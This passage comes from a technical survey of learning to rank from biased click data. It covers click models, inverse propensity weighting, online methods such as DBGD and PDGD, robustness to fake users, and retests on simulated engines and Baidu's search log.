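Comparison between results can fail it. Oosterhuis considers users who look at the whole list and choose one result with probability equal to its relevance divided by the total relevance of the list. The same arithmetic applies if they compare only two neighbours. Suppose that the neighbour has relevance 0.4:

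| Relevance of the result | Click probability | Factor needed to recover the relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.6 = 33% | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 50% | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 / 1.2 = 67% | 1.2 |

Each doubling of relevance adds the same 17 percentage points, so the graph is a curve. The factor that would undo the effect is the sum of the two relevances, but a search engine that already had that sum would not need to estimate anything.

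How much this matters for real search engines depends on how people compare results. Niu and colleagues describe a comparison-based model in which users compare a few neighbouring results, then either click one or move down the list. After a click, they may return to the same group. The relationship can still be a straight line if the neighbours affect only whether a user considers a result, but not if results compete for the click, as in the table.

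A ranker also doesn't need an unbiased estimate, since it only has to put results in the right order. When users choose between two neighbouring results in proportion to relevance, the more relevant one still gets more clicks, and the ratio of their click rates equals the ratio of their relevances. But a learner can make errors when it compares results that had different neighbours. A result of relevance 0.4 next to one of 0.8 gets 33% of the clicks, while a result of 0.2 next to one of 0.1 gets 67%. This resembles the quality-of-context bias that the Cornell researchers found when they reversed Google's list. A method that used the ratios within each page could avoid the error, but it would no longer be averaging separately corrected clicks. Oosterhuis concludes that methods for such behaviour will need a different form.

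### When a click model fits but the relevances are unknown

One alternative is to fit a complete click model to the log, with the relevances among its unknowns. Such a model can describe curved relationships. But Oosterhuis found no general guarantee that the fitted relevances will be right, even when the model describes users correctly. He gives an example with four results in two different orders, where we know every click rate exactly:

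| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | A, 90% | B, 64% | C, 40% | D, 5% |
| Second list | B, 80% | A, 72% | D, 20% | C, 10% |

Under the position-based model, if every user examines rank 1, then A has relevance 0.9, B has 0.8, and 80% of users examine rank 2. For the other two results, the click rates show only that C is twice as relevant as D. C could have relevance 0.5, with 80% of users examining rank 3 and 20% examining rank 4, or it could have relevance 1, with 40% and 10% examining those ranks. C would be worse than both A and B in the first case but better than both in the second. More searches with the same two lists would never determine C's relevance, but showing C or D at rank 1 or 2 would.

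Assumptions can also hide a problem. A method called pairwise debiasing, by Hu and colleagues, assumes that at each rank the click rate is a fixed multiple of relevance, t⁺ × r, and that the rate of not clicking is a fixed multiple of irrelevance, t⁻ × (1 − r). The two rates have to add up to 1. For results of relevance 0.2 and 0.6 at the same rank, this gives

0.2 × t⁺ + 0.8 × t⁻ = 1

0.6 × t⁺ + 0.4 × t⁻ = 1

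The only solution is t⁺ = t⁻ = 1, where clicks equal relevance, so the proof of unbiasedness holds only when there is no bias to remove. Oosterhuis notes that the method may still be useful in practice, since Hu and colleagues reported improvements on a real system.

He also points out that researchers who prove their estimators unbiased usually clip the weights in their experiments, which makes the estimators biased again. He recommends calling the field "debiased" or "click-based" learning to rank instead of "unbiased".

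### Penalising position and trust bias during training

If no formula can remove every bias, another option is to measure how much remains and train the ranker to reduce it. Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) do this for position and trust bias together in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*. In their causal diagram, bias can affect a click through whether the user examines the result and through whether the user trusts it enough to click. For each route, they estimate "leakage", the information the ranking scores carry about the user's behaviour beyond what the rank and the features already provide.

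Suppose the rank and features give a 50% chance that the user examined a result. If adding the score changes that prediction to 80% for half of the results and 20% for the other half, the uncertainty falls from 0.69 to 0.50 nats (a unit of information), so the leakage is 0.19 nats. If the score makes no difference, the leakage is zero. The training algorithm adds a penalty for leakage to its usual weighted loss, and increases the penalty while the leakage is above a limit, normally 0.01 nats.

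Gong and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the loss measured on biased clicks and the unbiased loss is at most a constant times the square root of the total leakage. In principle, an engineer could use this bound to judge how much harm the remaining bias might do. But a model has to estimate the leakage, and if that model is wrong, low measured leakage guarantees little. In their simulation with both biases, the version that penalised both routes misjudged examination probabilities by 0.237 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The dual learning algorithm, an existing method that learns propensities and a ranker from the same log, was off by 0.248.

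The rankings improved more than the propensities did. The table shows nDCG@10 on simulated clicks. The scores in the last column come from shorter training runs, so they are not comparable with the others. The bottom score in that column is for the best-performing version, which penalises only the trust route.

| Method | Yahoo, position bias | Microsoft, position bias | Yahoo, position and trust bias |
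|---|---|---|---|
| Naive click training | 0.715 | 0.343 | – |
| Pairwise debiasing | 0.751 | 0.331 | – |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.750 | 0.391 | 0.710 |
| Dual learning algorithm | 0.748 | 0.391 | 0.715 |
| Leakage penalty | 0.756 | 0.406 | 0.740 |

Gong and colleagues did not include the affine correction in these comparisons, although it was designed for trust bias and had been available since 2020. The results therefore show an advantage over methods that ignore trust bias, but not over the affine correction, which is the most obvious competitor.

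The simulated trust also differs from what the Google logs suggested. In the test with both biases, trust multiplied a result's click probability by a factor that depended on its rank and the production ranker's score. With a middling score, the factor was about 1.3 at rank 1 and 1.09 at rank 5. A result that nobody would otherwise click therefore gained nothing from being ranked first. In Gmail and Google Drive, the main effect of trust seemed to be extra clicks on irrelevant results. If the factor had depended on rank alone, ordinary weights could have removed it.

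The penalty also helped least where the bias was most severe. The researchers' method and its rivals performed about equally well when trust was set to be weak, but when it was very strong, the dual learning algorithm matched or beat the version the researchers had recommended as the most robust. They attribute this to penalty settings that were too strict for such data, so the people running a search engine would need to estimate roughly how much its users trust it before they could choose the right settings.

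## Learning by changing the results shown: random clickers and fake users

Weighting and the affine correction both need a model of how people look at results and trust them, and their corrections are wrong when that model is wrong. Online learning to rank needs much less of a model. The engine varies the results it shows and updates its ranker after each search, so it learns directly how clicks change when the order changes. The drawback is that some users see worse lists than the engine could have given them.

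### Dueling bandit gradient descent

Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, proposed the method that most later work built on, dueling bandit gradient descent (DBGD). In a bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly between options and gets feedback only on those it tries. In the dueling version, it finds out only which of two options won. DBGD compares rankers in this way:

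1. It makes a candidate by moving the current ranker's weights a short distance in a random direction.
2. When the next query arrives, it interleaves the results of the current ranker and the candidate.
3. If the candidate's results get more clicks, it moves the current weights a small step towards the candidate. Otherwise it leaves them alone.

As in other interleaved tests, position bias favours neither ranker.

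Random directions lead uphill on average. Suppose that a candidate in one direction wins with probability ½ + a, and one in the opposite direction with probability ½ − a. DBGD tries both equally often, so with a step of length γ the average movement in the better direction is

½ × (½ + a)γ − ½ × (½ − a)γ = aγ

Careless clicks shrink *a* but do not change its sign. But each win still moves the weights by a full step, so the ranker also wanders at random. If noise reduces *a* from 0.2 to 0.02, it takes roughly a hundred times as many searches for the steady movement to outweigh the wandering.

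Yue and Joachims measured performance by regret, the total amount by which the rankers in use fall short of the best one. If 60% of users would prefer the best ranker to the current one and 58% would prefer it to the candidate, the regret for that search is 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18. They proved that expected total regret over T searches grows no faster than T^(3/4). The bound on average regret per search therefore falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many searches.

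The proof of DBGD's bound assumes that quality changes smoothly with the weights and has a single peak. *Optimizing Ranking Models in an Online Setting* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) showed that linear rankers cannot meet these conditions. Doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged, so no single set of weights is best. Smoothness fails for a similar reason. Dividing the weights of two rankers of different quality by a thousand brings the weights a thousand times closer together but leaves the gap in quality unchanged. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for linear rankers, the kind researchers most often train with DBGD.

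### Pairwise differentiable gradient descent

DBGD learns only which ranker won, and not which documents deserved to move. Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2018), in *Differentiable Unbiased Online Learning to Rank*, instead learned from pairs of documents. Their method, pairwise differentiable gradient descent (PDGD), works as follows:

1. The ranker gives each document d a score f(d). PDGD draws the first result at random, choosing d with probability e^f(d) divided by the sum of e^f over all the candidates. It draws the second result from the remaining documents in the same way, and so on.
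2. PDGD assumes that the user saw everything above a clicked result and the first unclicked result below it. A click on the third result alone gives preferences for it over the first, second and fourth.
3. It weights each preference by comparing the list R that it showed with the list R*, in which the two documents trade places: weight = P(R*) / (P(R) + P(R*)).
4. It adjusts the ranker to make the preferred document more likely to come before the other.

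The weight separates a document's relevance from the effect of its position. Suppose there are only two documents, A and B, and the ranker currently puts A first in 80% of searches. B is better, but people look more at whichever is first.

| Order shown | Share of searches | Weight | Click only A | Click only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 80% | 0.2 | 40% | 25% |
| B, A | 20% | 0.8 | 15% | 60% |

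Without the weights, A wins 35% of all searches and B wins 32%, because A is on top more often. The weights make the two orders count equally (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8), and B then wins by 0.136 to 0.088. FairPairs achieves the same balance by swapping neighbouring results half the time. PDGD can show the order it ranks as better much more often and correct for this afterwards.

Oosterhuis and de Rijke proved that PDGD's average update for each pair favours the document that users prefer. However, the size of the update can differ from pair to pair, so updates in the right direction for every pair may not add up to the best ranking. *Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2020) therefore calls the method only "partially unbiased". The proof also assumes that users are more likely to click the better of two documents when both appear in the same place among the same neighbours. Enticing summaries break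 this assumption, so PDGD, like FairPairs, cannot correct for them.

### What exploration costs users

Trying new rankings is called exploration, and showing the best ranking found so far is called exploitation. Hofmann (2013), in *Fast and Reliable Online Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval*, points out that exploration can greatly reduce user satisfaction, because people always expect useful results.

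To measure this cost, researchers add up the nDCG of the lists users see during learning, giving early searches more weight. The 2018 experiments covered 10,000 searches, and each search counted 0.05% less than the one before. Dividing the totals by the highest possible total gives a weighted average. The table shows the results on Yahoo's data with simulated users who make no mistakes. Every learner started without a useful ranker.

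| Learner | Average nDCG@10 shown during learning | nDCG@10 of the final ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Older pairwise method | 0.52 | 0.709 |
| DBGD | 0.58 | 0.684 |
| PDGD | 0.68 | 0.736 |

The older pairwise method puts randomly chosen documents into the list. It ended with a better ranker than DBGD but showed users worse results while learning. PDGD explores less where its scores are far apart. If it gives document A a 99% chance of beating document B, it puts B above A in only one of a hundred searches. It may still vary the order freely for another query, whereas DBGD cannot adjust its exploration to the query.

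With PDGD, a small neural network needed 3,000 to 20,000 searches, depending on the noise, to catch up with a linear ranker, but it was better in the long run. Early users of a more powerful ranker therefore get worse results for the benefit of later users.

### The standard simulated users

Most of these experiments use the same few simulated users. Each user reads down a list of ten results and clicks each one with a probability that depends only on its grade. After a click, the user may stop. The table gives the probability of a click for each grade, with the probability of stopping after that click in brackets.

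| Simulated user | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 (–) | 0.20 (0) | 0.40 (0) | 0.80 (0) | 1.00 (0) |
| Navigational | 0.05 (0.2) | 0.30 (0.3) | 0.50 (0.5) | 0.70 (0.7) | 0.95 (0.9) |
| Informational | 0.40 (0.1) | 0.60 (0.2) | 0.70 (0.3) | 0.80 (0.4) | 0.90 (0.5) |
| Nearly random | 0.40 (0.5) | 0.45 (0.5) | 0.50 (0.5) | 0.55 (0.5) | 0.60 (0.5) |

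The navigational user is looking for one particular page, while the informational user has no specific need and clicks on many things. If the first result has grade 4, the navigational user keeps reading 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) of the time, compared with 55% for the informational user. The nearly random user is only 1.5 times as likely to click a perfect result as a useless one.

Unlike the simulated searchers in the Cornell experiment, these users do not run out of patience or try another query. As in that experiment, the program generates each mistake independently. Two documents with the same grade are equally tempting, so the tests cover click noise and position bias but not misleading summaries.

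### How noise affects speed and final quality

The 2018 experiments used the first three users and the 2019 ones used perfect and nearly random users for a million searches. The table shows the nDCG@10 of the final linear rankers on Yahoo's data. (DBGD used smaller steps in the longer runs.)

| Learner | Perfect, 10,000 searches | Navigational, 10,000 | Informational, 10,000 | Perfect, 1 million | Nearly random, 1 million |
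|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBGD | 0.684 | 0.661 | 0.620 | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| PDGD | 0.736 | 0.725 | 0.713 | 0.752 | 0.730 |

With PDGD, a million searches by nearly random users produced a slightly worse ranker than 10,000 searches by perfect ones. Noise this heavy greatly slows learning, but on all three collections of graded documents, PDGD's final score was less than 0.03 lower than with perfect users. The drop was larger for DBGD, whose score on Microsoft's data fell from 0.426 with perfect users to 0.320 with nearly random ones, while PDGD's fell only from 0.442 to 0.420.

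DBGD has problems besides noise. Oosterhuis and de Rijke also tested a version that picked the winner of each comparison by its true nDCG on the query instead of by clicks. It scored 0.744 on Yahoo's data, still below PDGD with perfect users. They had no theoretical explanation for the difference. A plausible explanation is that a single win or loss gives little information about which of several hundred weights to change.

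They also checked whether PDGD depended on users reading from the top down. In another version of the nearly random user, the chance of looking at a result was 1 divided by its rank, whatever the user did with the other results. This often made PDGD's assumption that users see everything above a click false, but its score on Yahoo's data barely changed (0.729).

### Reusing past searches

Another way to cope with noise is to use each click more than once. DBGD discards the clicks from a comparison after updating the ranker. *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval from User Interactions* (Hofmann, Whiteson and colleagues, 2014) describes a form of interleaving that allows them to be reused. Each ranker draws its results at random, strongly favouring those it ranks highest. With four documents, the chance of each being drawn first might be 85%, 10%, 3% and 2%, from highest-ranked to lowest.

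Every order can therefore occur, and a list from an old comparison could also have come from a new pair of rankers. If the new pair would show that list five times as often as the old pair did, each click on the list counts five times. This is called importance sampling, and it uses the same idea as inverse propensity weighting.

Hofmann and colleagues combined old clicks with new ones to make each comparison more reliable. In a separate method, they used old clicks to screen many candidates and tested only the most promising on users. Learning with screening was up to a thousand times faster than learning without old clicks, and screening helped most when users' clicks were noisy.

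Those results covered only about the first thousand searches. According to Oosterhuis and de Rijke, later work found that performance fell drastically in longer runs because the historical data introduced bias. That data reduced random error, which more searches would have reduced anyway, but it also added a systematic error that more searches did not remove.

### Intervening compared with modelling

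An engine can also leave its results unchanged and train on weighted clicks from the log. Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2019), in *To Model or to Intervene*, compared the two approaches. They started from a production ranker trained on 1% of Yahoo's training queries. PDGD improved it by varying the results, while two weighted learners used clicks on the production ranker's lists. One was based on the method of Joachims and colleagues, and the other was designed to optimise a measure close to nDCG. Both received the true propensities, an advantage a real engine would not have.

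The researchers simulated a million searches by each of three kinds of user. Perfect users looked at every result available to them. "Binarized" users clicked every result of grade 3 or 4 that they looked at, and 10% of the others. Nearly random users clicked with the probabilities given above. For the last two kinds, the chance of looking at the result at rank k was (1/k)^η, with η = 1 or 2. In half the tests, users could see only the first ten results. The table shows which approach produced the better ranker.

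| Simulated users | All results visible | Only ten results visible |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About equal | PDGD |
| Binarized, η = 1 | Weighted clicks | PDGD |
| Nearly random, η = 1 | PDGD | PDGD |
| Binarized, η = 2 | PDGD | PDGD |
| Nearly random, η = 2 | PDGD | PDGD |

The weighted learners predictably lost under selection bias, since they cannot correct for results that nobody sees. More surprisingly, they also failed when users clicked almost at random. With η = 1 and all results visible, they were worse after a million searches than the production ranker they had started from, even though every condition for unbiased weighting held.

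Variance probably explains this. Suppose a result of grade 4 and one of grade 0 both appear at rank 10, where one user in ten looks. With binarized users, their weighted click rates are 1.0 and 0.1, and it takes about 50 searches for each result before the difference between the measured rates is twice its typical error. With nearly random users, the rates are 0.6 and 0.4, and it takes about 950 searches. If η is 2, only one user in a hundred looks at rank 10, and the same comparison with nearly random users takes about 10,000. A million searches spread over all of Yahoo's training queries provide only a few dozen per query, although the learner can pool evidence from similar documents. An estimate that is correct on average therefore helps little, because the learner has too few searches to get near that average. PDGD's weights always lie between 0 and 1, so no single click can dominate.

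PDGD initially showed users much worse lists than the production ranker did. It overtook the production ranker within 1,000 searches with perfect users, 2,000 with binarized users and 21,000 with nearly random ones. The researchers found no evidence that PDGD learned from fewer searches than the weighted learners did. Where both approaches reached the same quality, they needed about the same amount of data.

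Jagerman and colleagues also tried a compromise, in which the engine replaced its production ranker with the newly trained one every 200,000 searches. This helped the weighted learners considerably when only ten results were visible, because each new ranker showed users different documents. With little noise, the version designed for nDCG even gave users better results during learning than PDGD, because it did no random exploration. But with nearly random users, the engine deployed a degraded ranker, and the clicks on its results made the next one worse.

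The weighted methods in that test did not make full use of such changes of ranker. *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) introduced an estimator that takes them into account and also corrects for position, trust and selection bias. Suppose that 10% of users look at a document under the first ranker and 50% under the second, and that each ranker handles half of the searches. Ordinary weighting counts each click on the document 10 times under the first ranker and twice under the second. We can instead use the average chance, 30%, and count every click about 3.3 times. The estimate is still right on average, but its variance is a little over half that of ordinary weighting. In simulations, the new estimator benefited greatly from changes of ranker, unlike earlier weighted methods.

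### A guarantee for imperfect feedback

Shivaswamy and Joachims derived a condition for how good feedback has to be for learning to succeed, which none of these experiments shows. Their condition applies to a setting they call coactive learning, where the engine shows its best ranking and the user's behaviour points to another that is usually better, though rarely the best possible. For example, if an engine shows A, B, C, D and the user clicks B and D, the engine infers that B, D, A, C would have been better. The engine relies on users to find the alternatives instead of exploring at random.

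Let U be a ranking's value to the user. The quality of the feedback depends on two numbers, α and ξ:

U(feedback) − U(shown) ≥ α × [U(best) − U(shown)] − ξ

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the feedback should achieve, and ξ is the amount by which it falls short. If the ranking shown is worth 6, the best ranking is worth 10 and α is 0.25, the feedback should be worth at least 7. If the feedback is worth only 5, ξ is 2.

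The learning algorithm adds the features of the feedback ranking to its weights and subtracts those of the ranking it showed. If U is a weighted sum of features, then after T searches

average regret ≤ (average ξ) / α + 2R‖w‖ / (α√T)

where regret is now the value lost by not showing the best ranking, R is the maximum length of a feature vector, and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of true weights. The second term shrinks as searches accumulate. The first shrinks only if the feedback stops falling short.

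Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved a version in which feedback only has to be good enough on average over the user's possible responses. This version treats random and systematic errors differently. In the example, suppose the user's clicks improve the ranking by 2 with probability 75% and make it worse by 2 with probability 25%. Each bad response falls 3 short of the required gain, so the average ξ is 0.75 and the first version's bound never drops below 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. But the expected gain is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1, exactly what α requires. If feedback keeps gaining a quarter of the remaining gap on average, the second version's bound goes to zero. If people consistently prefer a bad result with an enticing summary, the average gain falls short, and more searches will not remove the part of the bound due to that shortfall.

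In a test on Yahoo's data, simulated users took the five results that judges had graded highest among the first ten and moved them to the top. No weighted sum of the features matched the judges' grades exactly, and regret levelled off above zero, as the formula allows.

### Fake users

All these results concern people who are trying to find something, but *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) studies clicks from people trying to mislead the ranker. On shopping sites, sellers can hire click farms to click on their products. The paper cites a press report that some Amazon sellers paid $10,000 a month to companies that promised them top positions.

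They examined a common type of learner called UCB (upper confidence bound), which ranks products by their observed click rate plus a bonus that is larger for products with fewer views. A typical bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of customers so far and n is the number who have viewed the product. The bonus normally ensures that a good product is shown again after an unlucky start.

Suppose that customers look only at the top product, and that 50% would click product 1 and 40% would click product 2. A seller of product 2 can defeat the learner like this:

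1. The first 400 visitors are fake and click nothing. The learner alternates between the products, and each ends up with 200 views and a click rate of zero.
2. The next 134 visitors are also fake and click product 2 whenever it is on top. After the first such click it stays on top, and its rate rises to 134 / 334 = 0.40.
3. Real customers now arrive and see product 2. They click it 40% of the time, so its rate stays where it is.

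Product 1 still has a click rate of zero. Even after a million visitors, its bonus is only √(2 × 13.8 / 200) = 0.37, less than product 2's rate, so the learner never puts it on top again. The site lost roughly 100,000 clicks because of 534 fake users, about 0.05% of its visitors. PDGD, by contrast, learned from users who clicked 40% of the useless results they considered. The number of false clicks matters less than whether they all bias the learner in the same direction when it has little other evidence.

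Golrezaei and colleagues proved that this weakness is general. On the order of (log T)² fake users can make the loss grow in proportion to T, the total number of visitors. Real customers cannot correct the mistake, because they no longer get a chance to click the better product.

The first remedy, Fake-Aware Ranking, requires an upper limit F on the number of fake users. It widens the margin of error around each product's click rate to allow for the largest change that F fake users could have caused. In the example, 534 fake users could move a rate based on 200 views to almost anything, but they could move one based on 20,000 views by at most 0.027. The algorithm therefore takes longer to conclude that one product is better than another, and then keeps them in that order. Its loss grows at most in proportion to log T + F, so each additional fake user can add only a limited amount to the loss.

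A site usually doesn't know F. The second algorithm, Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning, runs about log₂ T learners side by side, which is 20 for a million visitors. It assigns each visitor to one learner at random, and each learner receives half as many visitors as the one before. The tenth sees about 1,000 of the million visitors and, on average, half a fake user, so it reaches reliable conclusions slowly. The first learner is faster, but fake users can easily skew its conclusions. The algorithm therefore passes conclusions from the later learners to the earlier ones, and lets the later learners use some of the earlier ones' clicks.

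The loss of this second algorithm grows at most in proportion to F × log T. This guarantee is weaker than the first algorithm's, but the second algorithm performed better in simulations with artificial data, even though it was not given F. Both guarantees are useful only when fake users are rare. If one visitor in a hundred is always fake, F grows in proportion to T, and neither bound rules out a loss that continues for as long as the site operates.

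## Retests with better rankers and with Baidu's search logs

In most of the simulations that supported weighting, the production ranker was weak and the simulated users behaved as the correction assumed. A large search engine has a strong ranker and users who read results in many ways, and its operators may not want to shuffle results just to measure propensities. Niu and colleagues varied these conditions in their 2024 reproducibility study, the source of the click models in the first section. Other researchers tried the same corrections on real clicks from Baidu and compared the resulting rankings with experts' grades. In both kinds of test, the corrections often did no better than naive click training.

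### Twenty-four simulated search engines

Niu and colleagues trained two neural networks as production rankers, a weak one on 1% of Yahoo's graded training data and a stronger one on 20%. As in PDGD, the engine drew the results one at a time, but it chose each document with a probability proportional to e^(ω × score). They ran each ranker with ω set to 0, which makes the order completely random, to 2, to 5, and to infinity, which keeps the order fixed. If two documents' scores differ by 0.5, the higher-scoring one comes first 73% of the time when ω is 2 and 92% of the time when ω is 5.

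Three types of simulated user searched with each ranker:

- Position-based users examined rank k with probability 1/k.
- Cascade users read from the top and always continued until their first click. After a click at rank k, they continued with probability 0.6/k.
- Comparing users looked at two neighbouring results at a time and chose between them.

When the first two types examined a result graded 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, they clicked it with probability 0.10, 0.16, 0.28, 0.52 or 1.00, respectively. Each training query had 20 searches, and users could see only the top ten results. The researchers trained three naive learners and five corrected ones in each of the 24 settings.

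### Estimating propensities from the log

The corrected learners had to work out the propensities from the clicks alone. One way is expectation-maximisation, which Agarwal and colleagues also used to measure trust in Gmail. Let θ be the current estimate of the probability that users examine a rank, and r the current estimate of a result's relevance. Under the position-based model, a user who clicked must have examined the result and found it relevant. For a user who did not click, the algorithm computes

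P(examined, given no click) = θ(1 − r) / (1 − θr)

P(relevant, given no click) = r(1 − θ) / (1 − θr)

It then averages these probabilities over all searches to get new values of θ and r, and repeats.

Result B from the first section has relevance 0.6 and always stands at rank 3, where one user in three looks, so its click rate is 20%. If the algorithm starts from the correct values, θ = 1/3 and r = 0.6, it computes that a user who did not click had examined B with probability 1/6 and would have found it relevant with probability 1/2. The new estimates are 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/6 = 1/3 for θ and 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.6 for r, the same as before. If it starts from θ = 0.5 and r = 0.4 instead, the two probabilities are 0.375 and 0.25. The new estimates are again 0.5 and 0.4, so the algorithm stops at the wrong answer. The estimates also stay unchanged for any other starting values whose product is 0.20.

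The algorithm is not at fault here. B's relevance is not identifiable from this log, because high relevance with low visibility produces the same clicks as low relevance with high visibility. Adding result A, which always stands at rank 1, does not help:

| | Users who see rank 3 | Relevance of A | Relevance of B | Click rate of A | Click rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 1 in 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 30% | 20% |
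| Second explanation | Everyone | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30% | 20% |

B is the better result under the first explanation and the worse one under the second. A billion more searches with the same list would only confirm the click rates. Putting B at rank 1 in a few hundred searches would show which explanation is right, because 60% of users would click it there under the first explanation and 20% under the second.

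The dual learning algorithm, by Ai and colleagues, trains a ranker and a set of propensities together. It relies on the examination hypothesis, under which dividing a click rate by the propensity gives the relevance, and dividing it by the relevance gives the propensity. If the ranker currently scores B twice as high as A, then A's click rate of 30% at rank 1 and B's 20% at rank 3 imply that rank 3 gets a third as many looks as rank 1. Each click at rank 3 then counts three times as much as one at rank 1, which supports the ranker's scores.

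With only these two results, dual learning has the same weakness. If the ranker scored A and B equally, the implied propensity would be two thirds, each click on B would count 1.5 times, and the two results would stay equal. In practice the ranker has to compute its scores from features that many documents share, and the propensities have to fit all queries at once, which can rule out most of the wrong answers. The standard form of expectation-maximisation estimates a separate relevance for every pair of query and document and lacks this help. (A variant called regression-EM, which the Baidu tests below include, predicts relevance from features.)

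### Results with the weak ranker

The table gives nDCG@5 on Yahoo's data with the weak ranker, a fixed order and position-based users. The cascade weights come from a method by Vardasbi and colleagues, which Niu and colleagues modified. It gives the first click on a page a weight of one and later clicks a higher weight.

| Ranker or training method | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|
| Production ranker | 0.618 |
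| Weighting, propensities from expectation-maximisation | 0.638 |
| Best naive training | 0.660 |
| Dual learning algorithm | 0.668 |
| Weighting, cascade model estimated from the log | 0.681 |
| Weighting, propensities from a randomization experiment | 0.699 |
| Training on all the grades | 0.715 |

Weighting with good propensities closed about 70% of the gap between naive training and training on grades, which agrees with the original simulations. Weighting with propensities from expectation-maximisation did worse than using no weights, partly because of selection bias. When the learners could use clicks from the whole list instead of the top ten, the score for weighting with these propensities rose to 0.678, above the best naive learner's 0.663.

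Expectation-maximisation beat the best naive learner in some tests. When the researchers strengthened position bias from 1/k to 1/k², it scored 0.674 against 0.639, which suggests that even a poor correction can help if the bias is large enough. It also scored higher on Microsoft's data with the standard bias, by 0.380 to 0.357.

Niu and colleagues also suggest that their clicks suited naive training better than those in earlier tests. In the simulations by Joachims and colleagues, users were as likely to click an examined result of grade 3 as one of grade 4. In the new simulation, clicks became more likely with each higher grade, so a clicked document was more likely to be better than an unclicked one.

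### Why corrections lose their advantage

When the production ranker was stronger, most corrected learners still improved on it, but they no longer reliably beat the two better naive learners. On Yahoo's data, for example, dual learning did better than naive training when the production ranker was weak, but slightly worse when it was strong.

One reason is that a good ranker has already moved most of the relevant results up, so clicks far down the list are more likely to be mistakes, and weighting magnifies their effect. A position-based user clicks a grade 0 result at rank 10 in 1% of searches (0.1 × 0.1), so in 20 searches there is an 18% chance of at least one such click. Weighting counts a single click ten times, while naive training counts it once. With one click, the result's weighted relevance estimate is 10/20 = 0.50 instead of 0.10, almost as high as a grade 3 result should get.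 Raw clicks also do less harm when the ranker is good, because the results that gain from position bias are mostly the ones that belong at the top.

Randomness in the production ranker can also remove the need for a correction. Suppose ten results appear in completely random order. Each result then appears equally often at every rank, so position bias multiplies every click rate by the same factor, about 0.29, and raw clicks already favour the right order. Weighting clicks by rank adds variance without removing any bias. To measure a result of relevance 0.5 with the same relative precision, a learner that uses these weights needs about 70% more searches than one that counts raw clicks.

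A learner that knows how the engine randomized the list can avoid this loss. It can average each document's propensity over the ranks where the engine might have shown it, as the estimator for changing rankers in the previous section does. All ten results then get the same weight, so the method becomes naive training, which is the right choice in this case. Niu and colleagues did not test this approach, because they assumed the learners knew nothing about the production ranker.

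Correcting clicks with the wrong click model could still help, even though Oosterhuis had proved that weighting cannot be unbiased when users compare results with each other. With comparing users and the weak ranker, four of the five corrected learners scored higher than the best naive one on Yahoo's data, though only the cascade weights' lead was statistically significant. On Microsoft's data all four leads were significant. This is probably because the comparing users also had a strong position bias, and an imperfect correction removed some of it. But the wrong model could also do harm. With cascade users, weights from expectation-maximisation produced a ranker that scored 0.615, slightly worse than the production ranker.

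### Baidu's public log

A simulation contains only the difficulties its designers put in. In 2022, Zou, Mao and colleagues published a log of about 1.2 billion Baidu searches from April of that year, in *A Large Scale Search Dataset for Unbiased Learning to Rank*. The log records 18 kinds of user behaviour, including clicks and how long each document stayed on the screen. Researchers can also train language models on it, because it includes the text of every query, title and summary, with code numbers in place of words to protect privacy.

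For testing, experts graded 397,572 query-document pairs, covering 7,008 queries. They were told to give grade 0 to useless or outdated documents and grade 1 to documents that helped somewhat but lacked authority or were not current. Grade 2 meant that the document met the need behind the query, grade 3 that it was also current, and grade 4 that it was both current and from an authoritative source. Of the documents, 55% got grade 0 and only 714 got grade 4.

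The graded documents differ from those in the click logs. About 99% of the logged searches contain no more than ten results, which had already passed through Baidu's full ranking system. The experts graded the top 30 candidates from an earlier stage of the search, then every thirtieth candidate down to rank 990. Grading these candidates tests whether a ranker can keep very poor documents off the page, but the users in the training data never saw most of these documents and so couldn't reject them.

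Zou and colleagues trained rankers on the clicks with four kinds of correction, and none did significantly better overall than naive training. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt this test. Putting the graded documents in random order scored higher than every ranker tested. The propensities used to weight the clicks came from a software toolkit rather than Baidu's data, and about a fifth of the documents in the log were placeholders, such as a box showing what other people had searched for.

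### The retest

Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders and trained new rankers on about 1.8 million searches. They estimated position bias in four ways. Three compared click rates for the same document at different ranks, and the fourth used regression-EM. With all four, they found a strong bias towards the top of the page.

The researchers then combined the corrections with three ways of training a ranker. A pointwise learner predicts the clicks on each result separately, and a listwise learner uses the whole list at once. LambdaRank compares pairs of results and gives more weight to pairs whose order affects the ranking's quality more. The table shows how well the final rankers agreed with the experts, measured by DCG@10, which is nDCG@10 without dividing by the best possible score. All the rankers used the same features, which came from a language model that the researchers had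 trained on Baidu's clicks.

| Training | Correction | DCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | None | 7.546 |
| Pointwise | Inverse propensity weighting | 7.436 |
| Pointwise | Two-tower model | 7.639 |
| Pointwise | Regression-EM | 7.657 |
| Listwise | None | 7.844 |
| Listwise | Inverse propensity weighting | 7.885 |
| Listwise | Dual learning algorithm | 7.890 |
| LambdaRank | None | 8.233 |
| LambdaRank | Pairwise debiasing | 8.216 |

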